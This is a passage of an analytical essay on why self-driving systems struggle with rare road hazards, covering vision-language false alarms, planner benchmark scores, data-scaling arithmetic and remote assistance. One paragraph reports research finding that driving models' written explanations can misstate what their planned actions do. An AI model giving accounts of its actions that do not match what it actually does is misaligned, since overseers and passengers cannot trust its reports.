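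These models also have trouble judging danger. In *Vision and Language* (2026), a general prompt about hazards produced false alarms about half the time. When a second, more specific signal was also required, the system still gave false alerts in 30% of the clips without a hazard. That rate could be tolerable for choosing which recordings to review, but not for braking. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) found that the models it tested were weak at anticipating hidden hazards on roads in Bangladesh.

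*Observe Before You Alert* (2026) reports that a vision-language model trained to warn drivers gave an alert in 88.9% of 2,211 simulated crashes, on average 7.3 seconds ahead, although the roadside camera angle was new to it. But every clip ended in a crash, so a system that always gave an alert would have scored 100%. The result shows that the model responds to unfamiliar scenes, but not that it can tell dangerous ones from harmless ones.

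Adding language to planners has so far made little measurable difference to their scores on Waymo's set of rare scenes. The test compares a model's planned path with paths that people have rated from 0 to 10. It deducts points for unnecessary braking as well as for danger. Published scores in 2025 were about 7.5 to 8.0. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 with a vision-language model, while RAP, a planner without language, scored 8.043. On the hardest scenes, the best scores were 7.251 with language and 7.204 without.

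A path far from all the rated ones still receives 4 points, so a score of 8 is less impressive than it looks. The test also does not measure detection directly, because a model may plan a good path without identifying the obstacle, or identify it and plan badly.

A model's written explanation doesn't settle which of these happened, because the model might write that it is slowing for a fallen ladder while its planned path continues at full speed. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a set of 1,000 rare scenarios, and its title states its main finding. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that such explanations can hide the real cause of an action.

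### Whether scale will shrink the tail

Optimists expect more data and larger models to fix most of these failures. Tech Brew (2026) reports the argument that end-to-end models can reason through scenes that were not in their training data. If so, a fleet needs to record only enough kinds of events for the model to generalise, rather than every kind.

The table extends Feldman's illustration, which applies to the part of this argument about data. It uses the same rule for how often each kind of example occurs and gives the approximate chance that the next example is of a kind not yet seen.

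| Kinds that exist | After 50,000 examples | After 500,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 17% | 2% |
| 500,000 | 32% | 15% |

Ten times as much data nearly solves the problem if there are 50,000 kinds of situation, but only halves it if there are 500,000. The disagreement about scale is therefore partly about how many kinds there are, and nobody knows that number.

Koopman believes the number of rare situations is effectively infinite, mainly because ordinary things can combine in so many ways. For example, a person resting a hand on a stop sign's pole means something different from a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole, although both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign. Just 100 ordinary elements can form 161,700 different groups of three.

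A model does not need an example of every group if it can combine what it has learned about the parts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help models handle new combinations of them. This is the most promising answer to Koopman's argument about numbers. But knowing the parts is not enough when combining them changes their meaning, as with the two stop signs, so a driving model also has to learn when this happens.

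Progress may also be slow for a reason specific to driving. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* points out that a driver can often respond correctly in several ways, such as moving left, moving right or slowing down, but a recording contains only one response. Common situations appear often enough for a model to learn the whole range, while a rare one may appear only a few times, with a different response each time.

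Koopman also doubts that retraining reliably removes a fault once engineers have found it, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses. End-to-end models may make such faults harder to remove, since it can be hard to tell which new training examples will change a bad behaviour. Koopman presents this as speculation, and the school-bus incidents could have had several causes.

Koopman thinks companies are easily a decade away from fixing enough of the tail to make the remaining risk acceptable, if that is possible at all, but does not claim that they must eliminate the tail. The evidence for that estimate is mainly news of robotaxi failures. These reports show that failures continue, but not how often they happen per mile. Waymo's low average crash rate suggests that a fleet can be fairly safe while many rare situations remain unsolved.

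Companies rely on remote assistants, people who advise a robotaxi when it requests help. Koopman considers them essential, but the car has to detect that it needs help, and learned models are often overconfident in unfamiliar scenes. The assistant may then need tens of seconds to understand the situation. A car that has stopped in front of a confusing obstacle can wait that long, but help would come too late for a car about to hit an obstacle it has failed to detect.
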